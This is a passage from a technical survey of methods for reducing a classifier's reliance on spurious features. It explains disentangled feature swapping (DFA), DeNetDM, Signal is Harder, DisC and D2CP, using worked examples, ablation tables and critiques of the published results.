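L_swap = W(z) · CE(C_i(z_swap), y) + λ_swap_b · GCE(C_b(z_swap), ỹ).

The label y belongs to the image that supplied the intrinsic features, and ỹ belongs to the image that supplied the bias features. The original pairs stay in the training, so the total loss is

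L_total = L_dis + λ_swap · L_swap.

With ten equally common digits, about 90 percent of the swapped pairs combine a digit with another digit's usual colour. A batch of 256 then contains about 230 artificial conflicting samples, compared with two or three real ones. With only two classes, a random swap restores the usual combination half the time. On BFFHQ, a batch of 64 therefore contains about 32 artificial conflicting samples, while a real one appears about once every three batches.

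When bias features are swapped between images, the labels for C_b must be swapped with them. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), who adapted the method to graphs in *Debiasing Graph Neural Networks via Learning Disentangled Causal Substructure*, explain that this preserves the correlation between bias and class in C_b's training data. If C_b were instead trained to predict the digit that supplied the shape, the swapped colour would carry no information about the target, while z_i would carry a lot. C_b would then learn to use z_i, and its errors would no longer identify the conflicting images.

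Fan and colleagues also describe the problem with a causal diagram that has two routes from the bias to the prediction. In the first, colour is part of the input, so it enters the features and affects the prediction through them. The second runs through the dataset, where colour tends to accompany shape and shape determines the label. Separating the features is meant to block the first route, and swapping them is meant to block the second.

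### One update with three digits

Suppose a batch contains a red 0, a green 1 and a yellow 0, and that yellow is the usual colour of a 4. The probabilities below, which the two classifiers give to the correct digits, are invented for the example, and the weights follow from LfF's formula:

| Image | Probability from C_b | Probability from C_i | Weight W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red 0 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
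| Green 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Yellow 0 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

After weighting, the yellow 0 accounts for about 85 percent of C_i's loss on the original pairs.

DFA now shuffles the bias features. Suppose the red 0 receives those of the green 1, the green 1 those of the yellow 0, and the yellow 0 those of the red 0:

| Intrinsic features from | Bias features from | Target for C_i | Target for C_b | Weight W |
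|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 0 | Green 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Green 1 | Yellow 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Yellow 0 | Red 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |

The shuffle has produced a green 0 and a yellow 1, which both conflict with the bias. It has also turned the only real conflicting image into a red 0, which aligns with the bias. The weights don't reflect these changes, because DFA reuses the W(z) of the image that supplied the shape. The two new conflicting samples therefore have weights of 0.09 and 0.23, while the new aligned one has 0.77. C_b also has to predict 0 from the features of a yellow image, which teaches it the wrong class for yellow, as the original yellow 0 does.

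DFA then adds up the losses on all six pairs and makes one update. The cross-entropy terms change E_i and C_i, and the generalised cross-entropy terms change E_b and C_b.

### How a swap changes what the network learns

The low weights on the artificial conflicting samples are less of a problem because they rise when C_i relies on colour. In that case C_i does well on an ordinary red 0, so its loss there falls to about the level of C_b's, and W approaches 0.5. The swapped pair then has a moderate weight and a high loss.

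A case with only two digits shows how large the effect can be. Suppose shape raises the correct digit's score by 1 relative to the other, and colour raises the score of its usual digit by 3. On an ordinary red 0, the correct digit leads by 4, so its probability p is 0.98. If the bias features are swapped for those of a green 1, the correct digit trails by 2 and p falls to 0.12. The gradient on the correct digit's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it is about 49 times as large for the swapped pair as for the original.

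This gradient reduces C_i's weights on z_b, because relying on colour now causes errors. It also reaches E_i, which can lower the loss by encoding shape more clearly. Before the swap, E_i learned almost nothing from a red 0, because C_i could already classify it correctly by colour. Swapping lets E_i learn shape from the aligned digits too, which is the purpose of the method.

However, swapping leaves the intrinsic features unchanged, so it does not show the network any new shapes. If C_i already ignored z_b, it would give the same output for z and z_swap, and the swapped loss would equal the original loss. The artificial samples are therefore not equivalent to the extra conflicting images in the experiment on variety. They help by removing a cue that let the network classify the existing images without using their shapes.

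The swapped pairs also do not remove the colour cue completely, because the original pairs remain in the loss and colour still predicts the digit in them. In the two-digit case, suppose every image is aligned, original and swapped pairs count equally, and shape keeps its advantage of 1. Without swapping, the loss keeps falling as C_i relies more on colour. With swapping, the loss is lowest when colour adds about 0.76. Real conflicting images, with their high weights, would lower that figure.

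After training, DFA classifies a new image with C_i(z), where both halves of z come from that image, so any remaining reliance on the bias half can affect the prediction. DFA discards C_b but still needs both encoders.

A harder problem is that colour can leak into z_i, and only the sample weights counteract this. Blocking gradients doesn't prevent it, because E_i receives the whole image, including its colour. Swapping doesn't prevent it either, because the label stays with the intrinsic features. If E_i has encoded in z_i that a 0 is red, that information remains when the 0's bias features are replaced with those of a green 1, and red still predicts 0. Once z_b is less useful to C_i, encoding colour in z_i may even be the easiest way to lower the loss again.

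Lee and colleagues are more optimistic in their supplement, where they give three reasons the features should separate: the different losses, the blocked gradients and the swapping. Swapping directly discourages each classifier from using the other encoder's features, which is weaker than their claim that it forces z_i and z_b apart. They attribute the remaining difficulty to the small number of conflicting images and to attributes as intertwined as age and gender, and suggest that complete separation may require components designed for a particular kind of bias.

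### When to start swapping

Early in training, E_b has not yet isolated colour and E_i has not learned shape, so shuffling z_b can pair part of the shape with the wrong label. Lee and colleagues therefore wait 10,000 iterations before shuffling, which is about 47 passes through the digits or 33 through the faces in BFFHQ.

The paper tests each part of the method by adding the parts one at a time. The table also includes the paper's LfF results for comparison. The conflict ratio is 1 percent, except on BFFHQ, where it is 0.5 percent. The paper's version of BAR includes some conflicting training images.

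| Method | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | BAR | BFFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 52.09 | 25.82 | 35.32 | 56.87 |
| LfF | 61.89 | 33.07 | 48.15 | 62.20 |
| DFA without swapping | 74.03 | 27.73 | 51.79 | 59.40 |
| DFA, swapping from the start | 72.29 | 32.81 | 49.97 | 61.27 |
| DFA, swapping after 10,000 iterations | 81.73 | 36.49 | 52.31 | 63.87 |

The NeurIPS version of the paper has an error in the Corrupted CIFAR-10 column of this comparison. Lee and colleagues give 52.31 for the full method there, but 36.49 in their main results. The longer version gives 36.49 in both places and lists 52.31 as the result for BAR, which the NeurIPS version omits from this comparison. The wrong number was probably left behind when the BAR column was removed. It makes waiting to swap appear to gain almost 20 points on Corrupted CIFAR-10, when the real gain was less than 4.

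With that corrected, delayed swapping did best on all four datasets. Compared with no swapping, it added about 8 points on the digits, 9 on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 4 on BFFHQ. On BAR it added only 0.5, which is less than the variation between runs.

The harm from swapping too early is less certain. Lee and colleagues write that it hurts performance, but on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and BFFHQ early swapping still did better than none. On the digits it did 1.7 points worse than none, a gap smaller than either standard deviation (2.4 and 3.8 points). The learning rate may also have contributed. Lee and colleagues began to lower it only once swapping had started, so a network that swapped from the first batch may have trained for less time at the full rate.

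Two encoders without swapping did better than LfF on the digits and on BAR, but over 5 points worse on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and almost 3 points worse on BFFHQ. This is possibly because C_i can get the corruption or the gender directly from z_b, whereas LfF's intrinsic network has no access to the other network's features. If so, joining the vectors can do harm without swapping, and part of the benefit of swapping is that it repairs this harm.

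Swapping also has a weight, λ_swap. It appears to be 1 on the digits and Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on BFFHQ, although the supplement prints one symbol twice in its list of settings. Someone with a new dataset would have to choose both this weight and the starting point without bias labels.

### DFA compared with other methods

Lee and colleagues compared DFA with plain training, LfF, and three methods that receive some information about the bias (HEX, ReBias and EnD). EnD trains with the true bias labels, while ReBias uses a second network that sees only small patches of the image, which suits it to colour and texture. The table leaves out HEX, which scored below plain training in every test.

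| Dataset | Conflict ratio | Plain | LfF | EnD | ReBias | DFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 35.19 | 52.50 | 34.28 | 70.47 | 65.22 |
| Colored MNIST | 1% | 52.09 | 61.89 | 49.50 | 87.40 | 81.73 |
| Colored MNIST | 2% | 65.86 | 71.03 | 68.45 | 92.91 | 84.79 |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 82.17 | 80.57 | 81.15 | 96.96 | 89.66 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 23.08 | 28.57 | 22.89 | 22.27 | 29.95 |
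| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 25.82 | 33.07 | 25.46 | 25.72 | 36.49 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 30.06 | 39.91 | 31.31 | 31.66 | 41.78 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 39.42 | 50.27 | 40.26 | 43.43 | 51.13 |
| BAR | 1% | 35.32 | 48.15 | – | 37.02 | 52.31 |
| BAR | 5% | 49.91 | 58.81 | – | 53.25 | 63.50 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 56.87 | 62.20 | 56.87 | 59.46 | 63.87 |

DFA beat plain training and LfF in every row, but its lead over LfF varies by dataset. The lead is 9 to 20 points on Colored MNIST, 4 to 5 on BAR, 0.9 to 3.4 on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on BFFHQ. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, at conflict ratios of 2 and 5 percent, the lead is smaller than DFA's standard deviation over three runs.

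Even DFA's large lead on the digits is uncertain, because LfF did unusually badly in this comparison. LfF scored 61.89 percent at a conflict ratio of 1 percent, but Lee, Park and colleagues later got 76.81 percent with it on a version of the dataset with the same numbers of aligned and conflicting images. Their figure is inflated because they reported the best test accuracy in each run, but the 15-point gap still suggests that LfF depends heavily on its settings and that a better-tuned LfF would have come much closer to DFA's 81.73 percent.

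Information about the bias helped only when it matched the dataset. ReBias beat DFA by 5 to 8 points on the coloured digits, where its patch-based network can detect the colour but not the whole shape. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 at ratios of 0.5 and 1 percent, ReBias did no better than plain training. EnD also performed about as well as plain training, even though it had the true bias label of every training image. DFA's lead over EnD may therefore show only that EnD uses bias labels badly when conflicting images are so rare, not that the labels are of little use.

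### Swapping in graphs and in images

Fan and colleagues' version for graphs, DisC, separates the input before it reaches the encoders. They turned each digit into a graph of at most 75 patches, with the bias in the background colour. A small network gives every connection between patches a probability c of belonging to the digit. One encoder receives the graph with its connections weighted by c, and the other receives the same graph weighted by 1 − c. The losses and the swapping are otherwise close to those of DFA.

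When 90 percent of the digits had their usual background and the rest had random ones, one standard graph network scored 28.97 percent with plain training, 56.65 with DFA and 78.14 with DisC. Swapping improved DisC further, but seldom improved DFA on these graphs and sometimes made it worse. Fan and colleagues conclude that swapped samples act as noise when the features are poorly separated. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' reason for delaying swapping, but it also means that a delay is not enough if the features never separate well.

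Other methods swap the bias in the images themselves. *BiaSwap* (2021) creates images that combine the bias attribute of a bias-conflicting image with the other features of a bias-aligned one. It adds these images to the training set of an ordinary classifier. A person can look at the images to check whether the swap worked, which is not possible with a latent vector.

Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, argue that augmentation in feature space usually fails to give samples that are realistic or varied enough. Their own method has three steps:

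1. A model trained on images and text lists keywords for each training image.
2. For each class, a statistical test selects the keyword that reveals most about the class, among those that make the class more likely. On BFFHQ it selected "woman" for young faces and "man" for old ones.
3. An image editor that follows written instructions changes the bias attribute, for example by turning a young woman into a young man. It also makes edited copies in which the class changes and the bias attribute stays the same.

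Seo and colleagues tested the method on training sets with no conflicting images. An ordinary classifier trained on the original and edited images scored 91.28 percent on conflicting digits and 62.46 percent on conflicting faces, whereas DFA scored 0.81 and 35.12 percent. The additional training images were not the main reason for the difference, because when they cut the edited dataset back to its original size, the average of aligned and conflicting accuracy on the digits fell only from 93.95 to 92.70 percent.

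Keeping the rest of each picture intact mattered. Replacing the editor with a model that generated new images from written descriptions gave an average of 69.05 percent on the digits and 62.02 percent on the faces, below the 68.64 percent that plain training reached on the faces. The generated pictures often changed the pose or camera angle, which the descriptions did not capture.

However, the comparison with DFA is unequal because the editor and the keyword model had already learned from other data what men, women and colours look like, whereas DFA learns only from the biased dataset.

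## What other designs make two branches learn different things?

Disentangled feature augmentation (DFA) trains two encoders of the same design on the same images, so only the losses push one towards shape and the other towards colour. Colour can still leak into the intrinsic branch, and only the sample weights counteract this. Other methods add another difference or constraint. One makes one branch deeper than the other, another requires the branches to reconstruct the image together, a third divides the input between them, and a fourth removes from each branch the directions that the other's classifier uses. Each design adds its own assumption about how the bias differs from the class.

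### A deep branch and a shallow branch

In *DeNetDM*, Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues (2024) give one branch more layers than the other. For Colored MNIST, the deep branch has three hidden layers and the shallow branch has one. They expect the deep branch to learn colour and the shallow branch to learn shape, which may seem backwards because a deeper network can compute more complicated functions. One sentence in the paper's review of related work reverses the two roles by mistake.

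Both branches train on every image with ordinary cross-entropy. If φ_b(x) and φ_d(x) are the features from the deep and the shallow branch, the prediction is

p̂ = softmax(f(φ_b(x) + φ_d(x))).

Here f is one linear classifier that both branches share, and softmax turns its scores into probabilities. Because f is linear, adding the branches' features has the same effect as adding their scores, which is the same as multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1. This is a product of experts, a way of combining models that Geoffrey Hinton described in 2002. One can test either branch alone by setting the other's features to zero.

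The shared prediction encourages the branches to learn different features. Suppose there are only two digits, and the deep branch has learned colour, so it scores each colour's usual digit 4 points higher than the other digit. If the shallow branch has learned nothing yet, the probability p of the correct digit is 0.98 for an aligned image and 0.02 for a conflicting one. The gradient on the correct digit's score is proportional to 1 − p, so it is about 55 times as large for the conflicting image. This resembles the weighting in Learning from Failure (LfF), although DeNetDM never computes a weight for an image.

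The same gradient also reaches the deep branch, which could learn shape as well. Swapping the two branches would not change the loss, so only their difference in depth can determine which one learns colour.

### Why depth should favour the bias

The argument is based on rank, the number of independent directions in which features vary. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues assume that colour has a lower rank than digit shape because it takes fewer bits to describe. They also rely on earlier findings that features have lower rank in deeper layers. In their example, a shallow network has room for 3K directions and a deep one for only K. Colour needs K directions and shape needs more than K but at most 2K, so the shallow network can hold both attributes while the deep one can hold only colour.

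A simplified calculation shows how extra layers widen the gap between low-rank and higher-rank attributes. Suppose each layer loses a tenth of the directions at random, and an attribute is useful only if all its directions survive. An attribute of rank r then survives d layers with a probability of about 0.9^(rd). After three layers, this is 53 percent for rank 2 and 21 percent for rank 5, a ratio of 2.6. After five layers, it is 35 percent and 7 percent, a ratio of 4.9.

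The paper offers two theorems in support. According to one, aligned images span no more directions than conflicting images, because aligned images of a class nearly all have the same colour. The proof assumes that shape varies in the same way in both sets of images, and that colour and shape occupy perpendicular directions. But the theorem compares two sets of images, not colour with shape, so it does not establish that colour has the lower rank.

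The other theorem bounds the probability that attribute i survives to depth d:

π_i(d) = O(ρ_d · r_i^(−d)).

Here r_i is the attribute's rank, ρ_d is the effective number of directions at that depth, and O means "at most proportional to". The experiments are better evidence than the theorem, which assumes that all the attributes are equally informative about the class. That is only approximately true when colour predicts the class correctly 99 percent of the time. The proof is also inconsistent, because a higher rank makes survival more likely in the derivation of one lemma and less likely in the derivation of the next.

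One experiment measured decodability, which is how accurately a linear classifier can read an attribute from a frozen network's last hidden layer. In untrained networks of three, four and five layers, both colour and digit became harder to read as depth increased, but the digit's decodability fell faster. Once training began, colour soon became easy to read in both the three-layer and five-layer networks, while the digit became easier to read in the three-layer one. The deep branch therefore starts training at a disadvantage on both attributes, with a larger disadvantage on the digit.

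Larger networks fit the pattern less closely. After 200 training steps on Corrupted CIFAR-10, the corruption was almost perfectly decodable in residual networks of 8, 32 and 50 layers, while the object's decodability was 18.74, 24.32 and 12.91 percent, respectively. The 50-layer network did worst, as expected, but the 8-layer network did worse than the 32-layer one.

### What happens when the depths are equal

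The most direct test gives both branches the same depth. The table shows accuracy after this first stage of training at a conflict ratio of 1 percent, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Dataset | Branches | Branch 1, conflicting | Branch 1, aligned | Branch 2, conflicting | Branch 2, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 5 and 5 layers | 44.94 ± 22.25 | 74.85 ± 12.71 | 17.25 ± 7.89 | 88.57 ± 9.50 |
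| Colored MNIST | 5 and 3 layers | 1.92 ± 0.29 | 99.92 ± 0.25 | 83.17 ± 0.96 | 88.25 ± 2.25 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 20 and 20 layers | 19.54 ± 11.16 | 85.83 ± 8.19 | 24.42 ± 16.93 | 86.95 ± 11.04 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 20 and 3 layers | 3.00 ± 1.29 | 99.34 ± 0.47 | 38.52 ± 0.99 | 76.72 ± 2.19 |

With unequal depths, the deep branch got nearly every aligned image right and nearly every conflicting image wrong, as a classifier relying on colour would. With equal depths, the results varied widely from run to run. It is unclear from the averages whether the branches failed to separate, or separated but took different roles in different runs. Either way, someone without bias labels would not know which branch to keep.

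The shallow branch learned more of the object than the deep branch did, whether it had more weights, fewer, or about as many. On the digits, it scored between 83 and 84 percent on conflicting images in all three cases. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, size affected its score, which was 39.05 percent when it was the larger branch and 28.64 and 29.78 percent in the other two cases.

Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues conclude that a large difference in depth works best, but their results on the digits are mixed. With a shallow branch of three layers, deepening the other branch from four to five to seven layers raised accuracy on conflicting images from 72.2 to 80.46 to 87.37 percent. With a shallow branch of six layers, deepening the other branch from seven to eight layers lowered accuracy from 80.42 to 69.55 percent. The depths therefore need some tuning. They tuned both branches on a small validation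 set with bias labels, so DeNetDM's published results depend on these labels even though it trains without them.

The separation also held when the bias was weaker. At conflict ratios of 10 and 20 percent on Colored MNIST, the shallow branch scored 93.12 and 94.49 percent on conflicting images, while the deep branch stayed below 4 percent. Plain training beat LfF and DFA at these ratios in tests by Vandenhirtz and colleagues, so depth may be a useful cue when errors are a poor one. Several biases at once are harder to separate because, according to the paper, the differences in decodability may be too small to assign each attribute to a branch.

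### Training a full-sized network from the two branches

A shallow branch may be too simple for photographs, so DeNetDM has a second stage that trains a new target network while both original branches stay frozen. One loss adds the target's features to those of the deep branch, which again rewards the target for learning what the deep branch gets wrong. The other, a distillation loss, trains the target to reproduce the shallow branch's predictions. The next table shows what each loss contributes.

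| Training | Colored MNIST, conflicting | Colored MNIST, aligned | Corrupted CIFAR-10, conflicting | Corrupted CIFAR-10, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 83.28 | 89.66 | 37.42 | 72.40 |
| With the summed features | 81.53 | 95.85 | 35.74 | 81.60 |
| With distillation | 83.41 | 89.86 | 38.34 | 68.52 |
| With both | 84.44 | 89.17 | 39.46 | 69.53 |

With the summed features alone, the target did better on aligned images and worse on conflicting ones, so it had picked up some of the bias. This fits the rest of the argument, because the target is about as deep as the biased branch and depth no longer steers it towards shape. Distillation corrected this, but the target trained with both losses beat the shallow branch by only one or two points on conflicting images, so most of the separation happens in the first stage.

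The method may also work on text. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues tested it on CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which toxicity often accompanies mentions of particular demographic groups. Without extensive tuning, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.33 percent, compared with 58.6 percent for plain training.

### Rebuilding the image from both codes

Signal is Harder, by Vandenhirtz and colleagues, adds a decoder that reconstructs the original image from the intrinsic features z_i and the bias features z_b. The two encoders and the decoder form a variational autoencoder, which is trained to minimise the difference between the original and reconstructed images while keeping the features close to a standard normal distribution. The bias branch uses generalised cross-entropy, as in LfF, and the focal-loss weights set each image's influence on the intrinsic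 branch. Unlike in DFA, each classifier receives only its own branch's features, so the intrinsic classifier cannot take colour directly from z_b.

An ordinary classifier can discard anything it does not need to reduce its loss, so a network that has learned colour may never encode shape. The decoder requires z_i and z_b together to preserve both. Vandenhirtz and colleagues assume that keeping this information available helps the intrinsic classifier find the defining attribute.

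But reconstruction does not determine which information goes in which half. The decoder can draw a red 0 equally well whether the colour is in z_i or z_b, and it would also succeed if z_i held the entire image. The decoder helps preserve the information, but separating it into the two halves still depends on the two classification losses.

The ablation in Signal is Harder compares two ways of weighting the images and keeps the decoder in both, so it does not test the decoder. The closest available comparison is between LfF and the version of Signal is Harder that uses LfF's weights. On Colored MNIST, the version with the decoder scored 2 to 10 points higher than LfF at all six conflict ratios from 0.5 to 20 percent. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it scored 0.4 to 9 points lower at all six. This may be because a small code can describe a digit completely, whereas rebuilding a photograph uses capacity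 on details that do not help to classify it. Vandenhirtz and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

### Showing the user the bias

The method is easier to interpret because one can change z_b and decode the result into an image. If the change affects only the bias, comparing the images before and after should reveal the bias. DFA can do something similar by swapping in another image's bias features, but a swap also transfers anything else that has leaked into them. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead look for the smallest change to z_b that makes the bias classifier predict another class. To find it, they adapted DeepFool, which finds the smallest change to an image's pixels that alters a classifier's prediction.

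The bias classifier is linear, so a formula gives the answer directly. Let s_y and s_t be its scores for the image's class y and a randomly chosen class t, and let u be the weights for y minus the weights for t. The smallest change that makes the two scores equal is

δ = −(s_y − s_t) · u / ‖u‖².

For example, if u = (3, 4) and class y leads by 5, then δ = −5 · (3, 4) / 25 = (−0.6, −0.8), a step of length 1. A slightly longer step in the same direction puts t ahead.

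To compare the two kinds of change fairly, they applied both to the same trained model. On randomly chosen coloured digits, the swap often changed the digit as well as the colour. The small step usually changed only the colour, though sometimes it had no visible effect. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, neither technique revealed the bias, because the features were not separated well enough. The evidence is a set of example pictures, with no count of how often each technique succeeded.

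Unlike DeNetDM, Signal is Harder used no bias labels to choose its settings. Vandenhirtz and colleagues kept the same settings at every conflict ratio and used the loss on a held-out tenth of the training images to decide when to stop training. They argue that anyone facing an unknown bias would have to do the same.

### Splitting a graph between the branches

DisC, the graph method of Fan and colleagues, gives the two encoders different inputs by dividing the weight of each connection between image patches. If x_i and x_j are the features of the two patches that a connection joins, its weight in the intrinsic branch is

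c_ij = σ(MLP([x_i; x_j])),

where MLP is a small network and σ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. The weight in the bias branch is 1 − c_ij, so whatever one branch gains the other loses. The same small network scores the connections of every graph in the training set. This matters because one graph cannot reveal that red backgrounds merely accompany 0s. Only a comparison of many graphs can.

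DisC assumes that the intrinsic attribute and the bias depend on different connections. This suits its test data, in which the digit is in the foreground and the biased colour is in the background. If the strokes themselves were coloured, the same connections would carry both attributes. The mask changes how strongly information passes between neighbouring patches but leaves the patches' own features untouched, so both branches still receive the colour of every patch, including the background.

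The benefit of the mask depended on the dataset. Fan and colleagues tested it on pictures of digits, clothing and handwritten Japanese characters. The table shows results for one standard graph network when 95 percent of the training graphs had their class's usual background and the rest had random backgrounds.

| Dataset | Plain training | DFA | DisC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 13.50 | 46.83 | 63.47 |
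| Clothing | 47.69 | 62.28 | 63.93 |
| Japanese characters | 20.70 | 33.08 | 36.63 |

DisC led DFA by almost 17 points on the digits, but by less than 4 on the characters and less than 2 on the clothing. In the ablation, which removes swapping from both methods, the mask helped in most but not all cases.

Two other tests suggest that the mask finds real structure. When the test digits had background colours that never occurred in training, DisC scored 65.48 percent and plain training scored 11.88. Fan and colleagues also used DisC's mask to weight the graphs' connections and delete the weakest ones. They then trained two other kinds of graph network on the pruned graphs in the ordinary way, and both did better than when trained on the original graphs.

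### The same design for patient records

*Causal Debiasing Medical Multimodal Representation Learning with Missing Modalities* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar split to hospital data. Its graph links each patient to the kinds of information on file, such as diagnosis codes, laboratory values and clinical notes. In each layer, a gate gives every link a weight of c in the intrinsic branch and 1 − c in the bias branch. As in DFA, both classifiers receive features from both branches, but each classifier's gradients are blocked from reaching the other branch's encoder.

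After 15 epochs, the method adds a decorrelation step that joins one patient's intrinsic code to another patient's bias code, using the same rule for the labels as DFA. Unlike DFA and DisC, it trains the intrinsic branch with plain cross-entropy and gives no extra weight to difficult patients, so it lacks DFA's only safeguard against bias in the intrinsic code.

In the main ablation, Zhu and colleagues predicted whether a patient would return to hospital, using the MIMIC-IV records and a graph network named GRAPE. The full method reached an AUC of 74.25, compared with 72.88 without the decorrelation step, 71.37 without the two branches, and 70.85 for GRAPE alone. Replacing the swap with losses that directly discourage the two codes from sharing information gave an AUC of 72.53.

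The two branches clearly improved prediction, but this does not show that they removed a bias. Nobody has identified the bias attribute in these records, so the method cannot be tested on patients known to conflict with the bias. In a smaller dataset on atrial fibrillation, age dropped out of the ten most influential features after Zhu and colleagues added the method to GRAPE. They interpret this as the network relying less on a spurious attribute, but age can be medically relevant to atrial fibrillation, so the network could also have lost a useful cue.

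### Comparing two images of the same class

Pairs of photographs can indicate where the intrinsic attribute is. For example, a photograph of a waterbird at sea and one of a waterbird in a forest share little besides the bird. In *Enhancing Intrinsic Features for Debiasing via Investigating Class-Discerning Common Attributes*, Park, Chung and colleagues (2024) pair each training image with a probably conflicting image of the same class. They find the regions that look alike in both and strengthen those that contributed more to the prediction for the conflicting image than for the original.

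To find partners without bias labels, the method starts with the images that several briefly trained biased networks misclassify. It then removes any image whose loss in the bias branch falls as training continues. On BFFHQ, the face dataset, 95.63 percent of the images with a falling loss were bias-aligned.

The choice of partner mattered more than the guidance about regions. At a conflict ratio of 1 percent on BFFHQ, accuracy on conflicting faces was 71.04 percent with random partners and 77.08 percent with selected ones. The full method, which also gives more weight to the likeliest conflicting partners, scored 77.56 percent. When Park and colleagues removed the guidance loss from the full method, accuracy was still 76.92 percent, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The network also trains on the partners themselves, so much of the benefit may come from showing it more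 conflicting images. Guidance helped slightly more on Waterbirds, where removing it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

### Removing the other branch's directions

In *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) start from a vision transformer that has already learned general visual features, and keep its weights frozen. A vision transformer processes an image as a sequence of vectors. Each branch adds its own extra vectors, called prompts, to that sequence. Training adjusts the prompts, which changes the features that the frozen network produces. With ten prompts per layer, training adjusts about 94,000 numbers, or 0.11 percent of the size of the network.

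The method, D2CP, first has to decide what the bias branch should predict. It derives a pseudo-label for every training image from a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise:

1. Train the diffusion model together with an encoder that summarises each image as a list of concepts. In faces, for instance, one concept may come to control gender.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the class from these concepts, using the biased training set.
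3. Within each class, take the images that the classifier is most confident about and average each concept over them.
4. Score each concept by how strongly its average pushes the classifier towards one class or the other.
5. Keep the concepts that rank near the top in both classes, and use a cut-off on their values to assign the pseudo-labels.

The scoring brings back the easy-to-learn assumption, because it treats the concepts the classifier relies on most as the bias. If the classifier relied mainly on the shape of the bird, the same procedure would mark shape as the bias and train the intrinsic branch to avoid it.

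With the pseudo-labels in place, D2CP trains one branch to predict the class and the other to predict the bias. Before each classifier sees its features, a projector removes the directions that the other classifier uses. Let W be a classifier's weights, with one row for each possible answer, and let the columns of B be perpendicular unit vectors that span those rows. The projector is

P = I − BBᵀ,

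where I leaves a vector unchanged and BBᵀ picks out the part that the classifier can respond to. If h_y and h_a are the features of the class branch and the bias branch, D2CP replaces them with

h̃_y = P_a h_y and h̃_a = P_y h_a.

P_a comes from the bias classifier and P_y from the class classifier. D2CP recomputes both at every training step.

### The projector in two dimensions

Suppose each feature vector has only two numbers. The bias classifier has two rows of weights, one for each value of the bias attribute. For this example the rows must be opposites, w and −w, because two rows pointing in independent directions would span the whole plane and the projector would erase everything. Let w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Then

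BBᵀ = [0.36, 0.48; 0.48, 0.64] and P_a = [0.64, −0.48; −0.48, 0.36],

with a semicolon between the rows of each matrix.

Take an image with class features h_y = (3, 1). The bias classifier gives these features a score of 0.6 · 3 + 0.8 · 1 = 2.6. Projection changes them to (1.44, −1.08), and the score becomes 0.6 · 1.44 − 0.8 · 1.08 = 0, so the bias classifier can do no better than guess.

The projection can also remove class information. If the class classifier uses the direction (1, 0), its score is the first number, which has fallen from 3 to 1.44. Even the vector (1, 0), which points in the class direction, becomes (0.64, −0.48) and loses 36 percent of its score. This happens because the class and bias directions overlap. The class score would not change if they were perpendicular and would drop to zero if they were parallel.

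The same happens in reverse in the bias branch. The class classifier uses the direction (1, 0), so P_y sets the first number of the bias features to zero, turning (2, 5) into (0, 5). This is meant to keep class information out of the bias classifier, so that its directions describe only the bias and P_a removes as little of the class as possible.

In the real network, the features have hundreds of dimensions, and the projector removes at most two. This limits how much useful information it can destroy, but also how much bias it can remove. If the class branch encodes gender in a third direction that the bias classifier does not use, the projector leaves it there. The bias classifier learns from features made with one set of prompts, while the projector acts on features made with the other, so D2CP also assumes that both branches encode the bias in the same direction. The shared frozen network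 makes this plausible, but the training does not guarantee it.

### D2CP's results and what produced them

D2CP trains both branches with Group DRO, using each combination of class and pseudo-label as a group. It also uses auxiliary groupings from XRM, another method that infers groups without bias labels.

Zhao and colleagues report worst-group accuracy on four datasets. In MetaShift, cats are mostly indoors and dogs are mostly outdoors. Their version of Colored MNIST has only two colours and two classes, digits up to 4 and digits above 4.

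| Dataset | Best earlier method without bias labels | D2CP |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 89.88 | 90.81 |
| CelebA | 91.1 | 91.80 |
| MetaShift | 77.5 | 82.20 |
| Colored MNIST | 90.5 | 91.99 |

D2CP leads on all four, but the margins are small. The largest gain is on MetaShift, where the smallest test group has only 65 images, so a score of 82 percent on that group has a standard error of almost 5 points. Zhao and colleagues took most of the competing scores from the original papers rather than rerunning those methods on the same pretrained network. They chose when to stop training by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires bias labels for that set.

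The ablation is more informative because it uses the same network throughout. It adds the pseudo-labels, the auxiliary groupings and the two-branch step in different combinations. The figures are worst-group accuracies with standard deviations over three runs.

| Components | Waterbirds | MetaShift | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.97 ± 2.78 | 71.65 ± 10.43 | 67.41 ± 4.49 | 9.42 ± 14.48 |
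| Pseudo-labels | 85.57 ± 2.53 | 75.86 ± 5.18 | 84.44 ± 3.38 | 87.20 ± 3.35 |
| Pseudo-labels, two branches | 83.28 ± 1.71 | 71.80 ± 5.36 | 88.71 ± 2.74 | 88.41 ± 1.25 |
| Pseudo-labels, auxiliary groupings | 86.88 ± 0.97 | 81.63 ± 0.07 | 88.86 ± 1.95 | 91.30 ± 2.18 |
| All three | 90.81 ± 0.31 | 82.20 ± 1.13 | 91.80 ± 0.27 | 91.99 ± 1.20 |

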